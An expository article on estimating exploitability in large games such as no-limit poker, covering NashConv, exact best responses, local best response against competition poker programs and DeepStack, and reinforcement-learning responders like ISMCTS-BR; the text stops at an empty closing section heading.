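# Estimating exploitability in games too large for exact best responses

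## What is exploitability, and why can it not be computed in large games?

In game theory, a strategy's exploitability is how much less it earns against the opponent best suited to beat it than perfect play would guarantee. Researchers apply the measure mainly to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and much of the work concerns poker. A computer can calculate exploitability exactly in a small game, but no-limit poker, Go and Stratego are too large for this, so researchers build the strongest opponent they can and measure how much it wins.

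### Strategies, equilibrium and the game value

A two-player game is zero-sum when the players' payoffs add up to zero at every ending. In many such games, neither player sees the whole situation. A poker player sees two private cards, the shared cards on the table and all the betting, but not the other hand. A player's *information state* is everything that player has seen so far. (Many papers use "information set", meaning the set of situations that look identical to the player.) A *strategy* assigns a probability to each legal action at every information state.

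Write $u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for what player 1 wins on average when the players use strategies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Player 2 then wins $u_2 = -u_1$. A *best response* to $\pi_1$ is a strategy for player 2 that wins as much as any strategy can against it. When each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*, and neither player gains by changing alone. A zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but they all give player 1 the same average payoff, the *game value*:

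$$v_1=\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

An optimal player 1 earns at least $v_1$ on average whoever sits opposite. Now take some fixed strategy $\pi_1$ whose quality is in question, the *target*. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define its exploitability as the distance by which its worst result falls short of the game value:

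$$\varepsilon_1(\pi_1)=v_1-\min_{\pi_2}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the target is optimal. The best response is computed from the target's action probabilities at every information state, but it cannot depend on the target's hidden cards, and the target's strategy stays fixed. Johanson and colleagues think an adversary who lacks the full strategy in advance is unlikely to win the whole amount, so exploitability measures a worst-case loss rather than a typical one.

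### A coin game

Two players each put down a coin at the same time. The table shows how much the column player pays the row player. A negative number means the row player pays the column player.

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | 2 | −1 |
| Row plays tails | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the row player shows heads with probability $p$. This earns an average of $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ against heads and $-p+(1-p)=1-2p$ against tails. Raising $p$ increases the first payoff and decreases the second, so the guaranteed amount is highest where the two are equal, at $p=0.4$, where both are 0.2. The table is symmetric, so by the same algebra the column player can hold the row player to an average of 0.2, the value of the game, by also showing heads 40% of the time.

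Suppose the target is a row player who tosses a fair coin. It earns 0.5 on average against a column player who always shows heads and 0 against one who always shows tails. Always showing tails is therefore the column player's best response, and the target's exploitability is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2.

A researcher who could not solve the game might instead train an opponent, called a *responder*, that ends up playing tails 80% of the time. Against it, the target earns 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1. Subtracting this from the game value gives an estimated exploitability of 0.1, half the true value. If the responder plays the equilibrium strategy, with 40% heads, the target earns 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, exactly the game value. The estimate is then zero, because an equilibrium strategy protects the player who uses it but is not designed to exploit the opponent's mistakes.

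None of these responders overshoots, and none could. For any legal strategy $\rho$ of player 2,

$$v_1-u_1(\pi_1,\rho)\;\le\;\varepsilon_1(\pi_1)$$

because the target's result against one particular opponent cannot be lower than its lowest result against all of them. In the poker terms of Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, an opponent that plays legal poker can never win more on average than the worst-case opponent. Every responder therefore yields a lower bound. Timbers, Bard and colleagues, in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that researchers can choose among several approximate best responses as circumstances allow, since each gives a valid bound, and the highest is the most informative. The evidence is lopsided, though. Large winnings prove that the target is exploitable, while small winnings are what one would see from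 a sound target and also from a weak responder, and the shortfall can be anything from negligible to nearly the whole amount.

The bound applies to average winnings, which take many hands of poker to estimate accurately. Winnings are usually measured in mbb/h, thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. (Some papers write mb/g or mbb/g, with "game" meaning one hand.) A player who always folds loses the small blind, worth 500, in one seat and the big blind, worth 1,000, in the other, for an average loss of 750 mbb/h. By a rule of thumb that Johanson and colleagues cite, a strong professional aims to win at least 50 mbb/h. *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, by Bowling, Burch and colleagues, uses a standard deviation of around 5,000 mbb for the result of a single hand of limit hold'em, the variant with fixed bet sizes.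 With that much variation, it takes about 38,000 hands to estimate a win rate to within 50 mbb/h with 95% confidence, unless the experimenters use techniques that reduce the variance.

### NashConv, or how to do without the game value

The value of the coin game took two lines of algebra. In a large poker game nobody knows the value, so the formula for $\varepsilon_1$ has a hole in it. NashConv gets round this by measuring both seats together. For a pair of strategies $\pi=(\pi_1,\pi_2)$, it adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response:

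$$\text{NashConv}(\pi)=\big[\max_{\pi_1'}u_1(\pi_1',\pi_2)-u_1(\pi)\big]+\big[\max_{\pi_2'}u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2')-u_2(\pi)\big]$$

The current payoffs $u_1(\pi)$ and $u_2(\pi)$ sum to zero, which leaves the combined winnings of two best responses, one in each seat. Adding the two strategies' exploitabilities gives the same total, because $v_1$ and $v_2=-v_1$ also cancel.

Suppose both players in the coin game toss fair coins. The row player earns 0.25 on average and could raise that to 0.5 by switching to heads, a gain of 0.25. The column player could cut the average loss from 0.25 to 0 by switching to tails, also a gain of 0.25. NashConv is the sum of these gains, 0.5, and computing it does not require the game value, which is 0.2. Measured against that value, the row player's strategy is exploitable for 0.2 and the column player's for 0.3, because the column player can lose 0.5 on average with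 a fair coin but at most 0.2 with perfect play. These exploitabilities also sum to 0.5, although each differs from the same player's gain. We therefore can't tell from NashConv alone which of the two strategies is worse.

Papers define exploitability differently, which causes mistakes. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for games research, defines it as NashConv divided by the number of players, so it is half of NashConv in a two-player game. Timbers and colleagues use the same definition. Halving suits poker because players alternate seats, so the value of a pair of hands is zero by symmetry and a best response wins half of NashConv per hand. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) uses "exploitability" for the undivided sum, which it also calls the "Nash gap". The player that always folds is therefore listed at 750 mbb/h by Johanson and colleagues and at 1,500 in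 a NashConv table by Timbers and colleagues, although the two results agree. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which reran published algorithms, had to choose one convention because the original papers used both.

### Computing it exactly

Finding a best response sounds like a search through all possible strategies, which would be hopeless even in toy games. Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, has 288 information states and, by the count of Bowling and colleagues, more than 10^86 deterministic strategies. But the target does not move. Once its probabilities are fixed, it behaves like a loaded die, and the responder faces a one-player problem that a single pass over the game tree solves. (The game tree is the branching diagram of every deal and every sequence of actions.)

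On the way down the tree, the algorithm tracks the probability that chance and the target bring play to each point. At an ending, it multiplies the payoff by that probability and adds the results over all the situations that the responder cannot tell apart. On the way back up, it adds the branches wherever chance or the target acts, and keeps the action with the highest total wherever the responder acts. The value at the root is the best response's average winnings. The algorithm must sum over hidden cards before it picks an action, because picking first would produce a responder that knows the hidden cards, and its winnings could exceed the true exploitability.

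One pass over the game tree is fast only if the tree is small. Johanson and colleagues put two-player limit hold'em at 9.17 × 10^17 states and calculated that visiting each one would take ten years at three billion states per second. (*Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) gives a later count of 3.16 × 10^17.) They cut the time to about a day with four changes.

The largest gain came from traversing the public tree, which is the game as seen by an onlooker who knows the bets and the shared cards but no private hands. Each public situation covers up to 1,326 possible hands per player. The algorithm passes down a list of probabilities for the target's hands and passes back a list of values for the responder's hands. It then looks up the target's strategy once where the old method did so up to 1,326 times, for an estimated speed-up of 110 times. At the end of play,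 comparing every responder hand with every target hand takes $n^2$ steps, where $n$ is the number of possible hands per player. Sorting the hands by strength and moving through them in order takes about $n$ steps, with a correction for hands that share a card, and this ran 7.7 times faster. Merging deals that differ only in the names of the suits made the public tree 21.5 times smaller, provided the target treats such deals alike. The remaining work split into 24,570 independent pieces of about four and a half minutes each, which amounts to 76 days on one processor or just over a day on 72.

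In 2015 Bowling and colleagues used this method to check their near-perfect strategy for limit hold'em and found it exploitable for 0.986 mbb/h. They consider the game essentially solved when exploitability is under 1 mbb/h, because a lifetime of play at 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day for 70 years, could not reliably distinguish it from zero. The two best responses also show that the game's unknown value to the dealer is between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/h, since the strategy wins at least 87.7 on average as the dealer and loses at most 89.7 in the other seat. The difference between these bounds is the strategy's NashConv, about twice 0.986.

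### Where exact computation stops

Limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, meaning information states at which a player must act. By Johanson's count, the no-limit game that the poker competition adopted in 2010 has 6.38 × 10^161 decision points and 6.31 × 10^164 game states. Both games use the same cards, but in the no-limit game a player may bet any whole number of dollars up to a stack of $20,000. The competition's 2009 game had stacks equally deep relative to the blinds, but they were only $400, which allowed fewer possible bet sizes and gave about 10^51 game states. Much of the 2010 game's size therefore comes from nearly identical bets, and Johanson sees little benefit to a player in distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet. An exact best response still has to consider both, because a flawed target strategy may react to them differently.

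Engineering improvements like those of 2011 cannot close that gap. The factors of 110, 7.7, 21.5 and 72 multiply to a little over a million, which would reduce a number around 10^164 to around 10^158.

Even the public-tree method fails in Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. The method stores a list with one entry for each hidden possibility. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) report 10^535 states in the game tree and 10^66 possible starting arrangements per player, compared with roughly 10^3 pairs of cards in poker. A list of 10^66 entries is too long to store. Perolat and colleagues call estimating a best response during training computationally intractable.

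When researchers can't compute exploitability in the full game, they can measure it in a simplified version that groups similar hands together, or test the algorithm on a different, smaller game. Both methods have drawbacks. Johanson and colleagues tracked strategies during training and found that exploitability in the full game fell quickly and then crept back up, while it kept falling in the simplified game. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that the usual small games reward near-exact play in a few situations that recur constantly, whereas a large game requires decent play in situations the program has never met. They wrote fast exact calculations for five mid-sized games, including Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, with up to 29 billion states and run times of roughly 30 to 90 seconds. These games are far better tests,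 but they are still seven orders of magnitude smaller than limit hold'em.

### Why not just let the programs play each other?

Tournaments take little computation and need no theory. Johanson and colleagues compared tournament results with exact exploitability for seven limit hold'em programs from the 2010 competition, where Rockhopper ranked first.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/h) | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
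|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper narrowly beat Hyperborean.IRO but was more than twice as exploitable. PULPO did about as well against Rockhopper as GGValuta did, but its exploitability was 160 points higher. A player's loss in a match is a lower bound on its exploitability, because a best response would win at least as much as the actual opponent did. Littlerock's loss of 77 therefore implies an exploitability of at least about 77, but the true figure was more than five times that. Rankings also depend on who enters. Timbers and colleagues note that program A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, in which case no single order of strength exists.

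Exploitability is not the right measure for every purpose. PULPO, for example, was deliberately designed to win more from weak opponents, even if that left it with weaknesses, and it won the 2010 event that rewarded total winnings. Rudolph and colleagues argue that low exploitability tends to go with reliable winning in complex games, but the table shows that the connection can be loose among programs that are all some way from optimal.

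In no-limit poker, head-to-head results and exploitability differed much more. Lisý and Bowling report that the margin in every match among the top three programs of the 2016 competition was under 24 mbb/h. When they tested two of them against a simple responder, each lost several blinds per hand, more than it would have lost by folding every hand.

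## How does local best response measure poker programs?

The responder in that test was *local best response*, or LBR, which Lisý and Bowling designed for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. LBR plays ordinary hands against the target without ever computing a full strategy. At each of its turns, it works out what the target may be holding, scores every available action as if nobody will bet again, and takes the best one. Because the players swap seats, LBR's average winnings are the estimate of exploitability.

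Each player gets two private cards, and a hand has up to four rounds of betting. The first round comes before any shared cards are dealt, the second after three (the flop), the third after a fourth (the turn) and the last after a fifth (the river). A player who faces a bet can fold, call by matching it, or raise. A player who faces no bet can check, which costs nothing. Going all-in means betting every remaining chip. If nobody folds, the players show their cards at the end and the player with the better hand wins the pot.

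### One decision, step by step

LBR's own two cards rule out 101 of the 1,326 possible pairs, and at the start of a hand the other 1,225 are equally likely to be the target's. This list of probabilities is the target's *range*. Each time the target acts, LBR looks up how often the target would have taken that action with each pair. Write $\pi(h)$ for the current probability of hand $h$ and $\sigma(s,h,a)$ for the target's probability of action $a$ with that hand in public situation $s$. Bayes' rule gives the new range:

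$$\pi(h)\leftarrow\frac{\pi(h)\,\sigma(s,h,a)}{\sum_{h'}\pi(h')\,\sigma(s,h',a)}$$

Suppose the target raises 90% of the time with a particular pair of aces and 30% of the time with a particular seven and two. If the two hands were equally likely before a raise, the aces are three times as likely as the seven and two after it. LBR uses the target's actual probabilities, which a human opponent would have to infer from experience.

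LBR then calculates $w$, its chance of winning if the hand goes to a showdown, by dealing every combination of the shared cards still to come and averaging over the range. Folding counts as zero, so the chips already in the pot belong to nobody. If the pot holds $P$ chips and LBR must add $c$ to stay in, calling is worth

$$U(\text{call})=wP-(1-w)c$$

A bet is harder to score because the target may fold. For each size $b$ on its list, LBR looks up how often every hand in the range would fold and weights the answers by the range to get an overall probability $f$. It also removes the folding share of each hand from the range and recalculates its chance of winning against what remains, $w'$. The value of betting $b$ chips on top of any call is

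$$U(b)=fP+(1-f)\big[w'(P+b)-(1-w')(c+b)\big]$$

Take a pot of 10 chips with nothing to call. LBR has a 50% chance of winning, so checking is worth 5. A bet of 10 would make the target fold 40% of the time. Mostly weak hands fold, so LBR's chance of winning if the target calls is only 45%. The bet is still worth more than the check:

$$0.4\times10+0.6\times(0.45\times20-0.55\times10)=6.1$$

If a bet of 20 would raise the folding rate to 50% but cut the chance of winning to 40%, it would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 20) = 5, no better than checking. LBR would therefore bet 10. When every option has a negative value, it folds.

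The formula leaves out a lot. It treats a raise by the target as a call, and it ignores LBR's later bets even though LBR will run the same calculation at its next turn. These errors do not invalidate the lower bound, because the formula only guides LBR's choices. The estimate comes from the chips that LBR actually wins, and a bad choice lowers it.

LBR requires unusual access to the target program, which must supply its action probabilities for every hand it might hold, after every bet that LBR considers. With $n$ bet sizes, one hand can take up to $1326n+1$ times as much computing as normal play. The factor falls to about $n+1$ for programs that re-solve the rest of the game during play, because they compute all hands at once. In Lisý and Bowling's experiments, a batch of 1,000 hands finished within half an hour when LBR could only fold or call, and generally took up to eight hours when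 it had 56 bets to choose from.

### What the competition programs lost

Lisý and Bowling applied LBR to programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Each program's developers had built a smaller game that groups similar hands together and allows only a few bet sizes. They then computed a near-equilibrium for it with counterfactual regret minimization, an algorithm that adjusts a strategy through repeated self-play. During a match, the program maps each real situation to the closest one in the smaller game.

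Baby Tartanian8 from Carnegie Mellon University won the 2016 competition. Slumbot lost to it by 12 ± 10 mbb/h, and Act1 lost to the two of them by an average of 17 ± 14 mbb/h. The local best response test covered Slumbot, Act1 and two older programs from the University of Alberta, Hyperborean 2013 and 2014. It did not include Baby Tartanian8, because the program's developers could not take part before the paper's deadline. Lisý and Bowling expected Baby Tartanian8 to be highly exploitable, because the developers had simplified its probabilities to save disk space.

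LBR played 50,000 deals twice against each program, once from each seat, so that neither side profited from better cards. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/h with 95% confidence intervals. LBR always checks or calls in rounds where it makes no choice.

| Actions LBR may choose | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | 1–4 | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
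| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | 3–4 | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
| Bets in the target's own smaller game | 3–4 | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | – | – |
| 56 bets | 1–4 | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
| 56 bets | 3–4 | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

The 56 bets are all-in and 55 sizes from a twentieth of the pot to about 95 times the pot. Act1 lost the least, but its highest measured loss was still 3,180 mbb/h after subtracting the margin of error. With 97.5% confidence, every program tested loses more than that to its worst-case opponent, which is over four times the 750 mbb/h it would lose by folding every hand.

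Even when it could only fold or call, LBR won between 407 and 1,048 mbb/h. A strong professional aims for about 50 mbb/h.

Lisý and Bowling also traced where the losses came from. A program can lose because it treats different hands as the same, or because it badly translates a bet that its smaller game does not contain. They had the bet lists for the two Hyperborean programs, so they could restrict LBR to bets that need no translation, and it still won more than 4,700 mbb/h from each. These programs had generally converged well within their smaller games, which leaves the grouping of hands as the main source of the loss. Allowing unfamiliar bet sizes added about 300 mbb/h to LBR's winnings against the 2013 version and nothing against the 2014 one.

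### Why LBR wins more when it waits

LBR won 763 mbb/h from Slumbot when it could choose from 56 bets from the start. It won 3,763 mbb/h with the same 56 bets when it had to check or call until the turn. Waiting until the turn to bet multiplied its winnings by about eight against the Hyperborean programs and by five against Slumbot, but by only 1.4 against Act1. The paper doesn't explain why the increase against Act1 was so much smaller.

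It may look odd that a responder does better with fewer choices, since a true best response never would. LBR can do so because it scores each action as though it were the last bet of the hand, and so places no value on waiting for information. Lisý and Bowling show the effect with a target that calls every bet whatever its cards. The best response waits for all five shared cards and goes all-in when it is more likely than not to win. That happens in half of the hands, and it wins three quarters of those bets. With stacks of 200 big blinds, the average gain is

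$$0.5\times(0.75-0.25)\times200=50\text{ big blinds per hand}$$

Local best response (LBR) goes all-in as soon as its chance of winning passes 50%, which may be before the flop. Later cards make many of those hands lose, but the chips are already committed. LBR wins 34 big blinds per hand this way, and 49 if it has to wait for the turn.

A second reason to wait is that the competition programs sometimes fold. LBR may assign a high value to a large early bet because the target often folds to it, but the fold ends the hand with very little in the pot. If LBR calls through the first two rounds, the target has more chances to put chips in and to make expensive mistakes later.

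Waiting until a later round does not always increase LBR's winnings. Against a target that picks legal actions at random, an LBR limited to folding and calling won 15.7 big blinds per hand when it could fold from the first round and 2.2 when it had to wait until the third. Giving LBR more bets to choose from does not always help either. It won 4,020 mbb/h against Slumbot with four actions and 3,763 with 56 bets.

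Researchers therefore run LBR under several settings and report the highest result. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where the exploitability is known. A player that folds to every bet and otherwise checks is exploitable for exactly 750 mbb/h. LBR wins the full 750 mbb/h when it is allowed to bet. When it can only fold or call, it wins 250 mbb/h, because it collects the opponent's small blind in one seat and breaks even on average at showdown in the other.

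### Act1 and Slumbot

Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, but LBR's best result against Slumbot was 718 mbb/h higher than its best against Act1. These findings are compatible because a match shows only how one fixed strategy does against another. Moravčík and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where an unexploitable equilibrium player only ties with someone who almost always plays rock, even though an opponent who noticed the habit would beat that person nearly every game. They also describe Slumbot and Act1 as statistically indistinguishable in direct play.

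LBR gives strong evidence that both programs have large flaws, but much weaker evidence that Act1 is less exploitable than Slumbot. Both LBR figures are lower bounds, so a program with a figure of 3,302 could have a true exploitability of 5,000. The ranking also depends on the settings. With 56 bets in all four rounds, LBR won three times as much from Act1 as from Slumbot.

### DeepStack, which LBR could not beat

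DeepStack, a program from researchers in Edmonton and Prague, computes its strategy during play instead of storing it in advance. Each time it has to act, it solves the part of the game just ahead, using neural networks to estimate what happens further on. It starts from the real cards and bets, so it doesn't need to translate an opponent's bet into a smaller game. The calculation produces probabilities for every hand it could hold, as LBR requires.

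Moravčík and colleagues tried four LBR settings. They designed the last one to attack DeepStack's play on the flop, where it depends most on its networks. The table shows LBR's winnings in mbb/h against DeepStack and, for comparison, Slumbot.

| LBR's choices | Against Slumbot | Against DeepStack |
|---|---|---|
| Fold or call in every round | 522 ± 50 | −428 ± 87 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet or all-in from the turn | 4,020 ± 115 | −383 ± 219 |
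| 56 bets from the turn | 3,763 ± 104 | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bets on the flop, then fold or call | 1,227 ± 79 | −602 ± 214 |

LBR lost every time. Moravčík and colleagues also varied the bets that DeepStack considers for its own next action, and LBR lost between 383 and 479 mbb/h to each of the three versions.

Exploitability is never negative, so these numbers are uninformative as lower bounds. The paper's summary table lists DeepStack at 0, with a note that LBR found no positive lower bound, so the 0 is not a measurement of its exploitability. Moravčík and colleagues conclude that either DeepStack is much less exploitable than the older programs or finding its weaknesses takes a more sophisticated search.

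LBR settings that won thousands of mbb/h from programs that group hands together, such as Slumbot, won nothing from DeepStack, so DeepStack probably lacks the large, easily reached mistakes that grouping causes. It may still have flaws that are smaller or harder to find. LBR lost 536 mbb/h to a program that keeps all hands distinct, although a full best response using the same bets would have won 90. DeepStack could have a weakness of that size even though LBR lost 383 mbb/h to it, and the result does not rule out a far larger one. With 56 bets from the turn, LBR did about as badly as if it had folded every hand, which makes it a poor test of a strong program.

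Human players did no better than LBR against DeepStack. In a study of 33 professionals, DeepStack won 486 ± 40 mbb/h over 44,852 hands after an adjustment for luck. Of the eleven players who completed 3,000 hands, it beat ten by a statistically significant margin. Unlike LBR, the players could adapt as they played, but they had no access to DeepStack's probabilities and only a few thousand hands in which to find a weakness.

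### Later use

LBR did not become the only standard measure for poker programs. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) complained in *OpenHoldem* that methods were hard to compare because papers used different metrics. Their benchmark offers four baseline programs to test against and a protocol of four metrics, including a responder trained with reinforcement learning.

Claims about a program's strength are still often based on matches. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) calls GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program, the strongest agent in no-limit hold'em because it beat Slumbot in 2022 by 194 ± 41 mbb/h over 150,000 hands. That margin is nearly four times the win rate a strong professional aims for, but as a measure of Slumbot's exploitability, it is about a twentieth of what LBR won from the 2016 version. The result also gives no upper bound on what GTO Wizard AI could lose to an opponent built to beat it.

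Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) report a more recent LBR result in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*. They trained a neural network entirely by self-play for four days on one graphics processor. A second network, called a critic, estimated how good each situation was, which helped to evaluate the first network's actions. The program does not group hands together or use a fixed list of bets. During training, they checked it with LBR and with matches against Slumbot. LBR took roughly 12 processor-hours for each saved version, compared with 120 for the matches.

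The final version effectively tied Slumbot over 900,000 hands, winning by 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/h. For LBR, Kubíček and colleagues report a value of −1,622.7 ± 158.9 without giving a unit or saying whose winnings it measures. The accompanying plot shows the program's own results against its opponents, so the value most likely means that the program loses about 1,600 mbb/h to LBR. If it instead measured LBR's winnings, LBR would have lost more than twice as much as it would by folding every hand.

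On the likelier reading, the program ties with Slumbot but loses only about 40% as much to LBR as the 2016 Slumbot did when LBR had the same four actions and also waited until the turn. The comparison is rough because the program played a later version of Slumbot. Its loss of 1,600 mbb/h to LBR is still more than double what a player loses by always folding. That figure comes from a single LBR setting, and the best setting varied among the 2016 programs, so testing more settings might well reveal a larger loss.

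## How is a best response trained with reinforcement learning?

LBR scores its options with a formula that ignores all later betting and works only in poker. Reinforcement learning instead trains a responder by having it play the target repeatedly. The responder receives a reward at the end of each game and shifts towards the actions that have led to higher rewards. The same method works in poker, Go and many other games, and the responder can learn things that LBR does not calculate, such as the value of waiting for another card.

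### A frozen target is part of the environment

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume a single agent in an environment whose behaviour does not change. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the agent takes an action, may receive a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. An opponent who is also learning breaks this assumption, because an action that worked earlier may fail once the opponent's strategy changes. Rudolph and colleagues note that when two learners play each other in a game with hidden information, each can keep adapting to the other's latest strategy, and training may cycle and end with a maximally exploitable strategy.

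Freezing the target removes this problem, just as it reduced the exact calculation to a one-player problem. Suppose the responder is in information state $s$ and takes action $a$. The probability that its next information state will be $s'$ is

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{h\in s}b(h\mid s)\,P(s'\mid h,a)$$

$h$ is a complete situation, including the hidden cards, and $b(h\mid s)$ is its probability given everything the responder has seen. The last term is the probability that chance and the target's moves lead from $h$ to $s'$. All of these numbers come from the rules of the game and the target's fixed strategy. The responder's own strategy cancels out of $b$ because the responder remembers its past moves, so they are the same in every situation it still considers possible.

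The responder therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which the reward is the result of the game. The strategy with the highest average reward is, by definition, a best response. Timbers and colleagues credit this result to Greenwald, Li and Sodomka (2017), who studied using reinforcement learning to find best responses.

In the coin game, if the row player tosses a fair coin, the column player loses 0.5 per round on average by showing heads and breaks even by showing tails. A responder that knows neither figure can try each side a few hundred times, compare the averages and choose tails, which is the exact best response. It doesn't have to learn to randomize, because against a fixed target some deterministic strategy always does as well as any mixture. The row player, as the target, has a harder task, because optimal play requires showing heads exactly 40% of the time.

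The reduction guarantees that a best response exists, but training may stop well short of it, in which case the result is still a lower bound on exploitability. Learning is also inefficient in small games. In an earlier version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues report that computing an exact best response in Leduc hold'em takes 30 microseconds, while their learning method took 150 seconds, five million times as long. They see no strong argument for training a responder where the exact calculation is feasible.

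### ISMCTS-BR, one move at a time

Timbers and colleagues developed ISMCTS-BR (information set Monte Carlo tree search best response), which adapts AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero chooses a move by simulating many continuations, mostly of moves that have done well in earlier simulations. A neural network guides the search with a first guess at how promising each move is (the *prior*) and an estimate of the final result (the *value*).

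ISMCTS-BR uses the same kind of search against a fixed target. At each of its turns, it does the following:

1. It works out the target's exact range with Bayes' rule, as LBR does, and draws one hidden state from it. In poker, this is a pair of private cards.
2. It plays the game forward from there in simulation. At its own turns, it weighs each move's average result so far, the network's prior, and how rarely it has tried the move.
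3. At the target's turns, it asks the target what it would do in that situation and follows the answer.
4. If the game ends, it records the actual result. If the simulation first reaches a situation that is new to the search, it stops there and records the network's estimate.
5. It adds the recorded result to the averages for the moves that led there, then draws another hidden state and repeats the process.
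6. After a set number of simulations, it chooses its real move according to how often it tried each option.

The responder keeps separate averages for each information state. A simulation in which the target holds aces and one in which it holds a seven and a two update the same entry if the responder's observations are the same in both. Timbers and colleagues do not start the search from the real hidden cards, because a best response must not depend on them.

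The exact range in the first step distinguishes this search from earlier ones for games with hidden information. In the example from the previous section, a raise made a pair of aces three times as likely as a seven and a two. A search that kept drawing the two hands equally often would overestimate its chance of winning and call too often. According to Timbers and colleagues, the older form of the search can exploit basic opponents, but it does not converge to an exact best response however long it runs.

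The network learns from the finished games. Let $z$ be the result of a game, $v$ the network's value for a position in it, $p(a)$ its prior for move $a$, and $q(a)$ the share of simulations that the search spent on that move. Training reduces the loss

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a q(a)\log p(a)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term brings the value closer to the actual result. The second shifts the prior towards the moves the search rated highly, so the next search starts from a better guess. The third keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small to limit overfitting. The network's input contains only what the responder can see, so its value is an average over the target's possible hidden cards. The value also reflects the betting that followed in real games.

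### What it costs, and where it stops working

Each experiment in the published version used roughly 128 of Google's TPUv4 neural-network chips to play games and four older TPUv2 chips to train the network. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 2,048 examples each, or about 205 million examples in total. The original AlphaZero work trained for 800,000 steps. The reported score is an average over the network's last five updates, so a single lucky version does not determine it.

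The amount of search matters too. In the earlier version, Timbers and colleagues varied the settings for games with hidden information and found that the number of simulations per move had a "massive impact", while the network's design made little difference. They settled on 800 simulations, and with that much search ISMCTS-BR came close to the exact answer in most of the small games where they could check it. They didn't tune the settings for the experiments against AlphaZero because each run took too much computing.

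More chips would not make the method work in every game, because it has to build the range explicitly by listing a probability for every hidden state the target might be in. In Texas hold'em, the list has at most 1,326 entries. In Go and chess nothing is hidden, so the list has a single entry and the method becomes ordinary tree search against a fixed opponent. The method also works in Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a fugitive they usually can't see, because the fugitive's possible positions are few enough to list. It would fail in Stratego, where a player can arrange the hidden pieces in far too many ways for a computer to list. Timbers and colleagues suggest that a model that generates plausible moves for the target might remove the need for the list, but they did not test one.

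### Plainer responders

A responder can also be trained without a range or search. It plays complete games, sees only what any player would see, and learns from the results. Two common algorithms for this are deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). DQN learns to predict the future reward of each available action, and the responder takes the action with the highest prediction. PPO adjusts the action probabilities directly, raising those of actions that did better than expected and limiting how much the strategy can change in one update.

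OpenHoldem, a poker benchmark by Li and colleagues, includes a responder of this kind. The researcher treats the poker program as part of the environment, trains an opponent against it with DQN, PPO or a similar algorithm, and then plays the two against each other. A technique called AIVAT reduces the effect of luck in the final match by adjusting each result for lucky or unlucky cards and for random choices by players whose strategies are known. These adjustments don't change the expected result.

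Li and colleagues describe this responder but report no result from it. They tested their own program, which they trained with reinforcement learning, against LBR, which lost by 336 mbb/h over 40,000 hands. They take this as evidence of low exploitability, but like DeepStack's results, it gives no positive lower bound. A trained responder might have done better than LBR, although training one in no-limit hold'em is difficult. Li and colleagues had trouble getting standard PPO to converge for their own program, partly because results vary so much from hand to hand, and had to modify the algorithm.

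*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a plain PPO responder, trained until it stopped improving, won more than half of its games against every frozen agent in the comparison. One of those agents, trained with PPO in a single-player setting, lost 99% of its games from either side. If the two sides of the game are evenly matched, a win rate above half shows that none of the agents plays an equilibrium strategy. The paper also concludes that none is close to equilibrium, which doesn't follow from a win rate that might be only slightly above half.

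### Solly, the Liar's Poker agent

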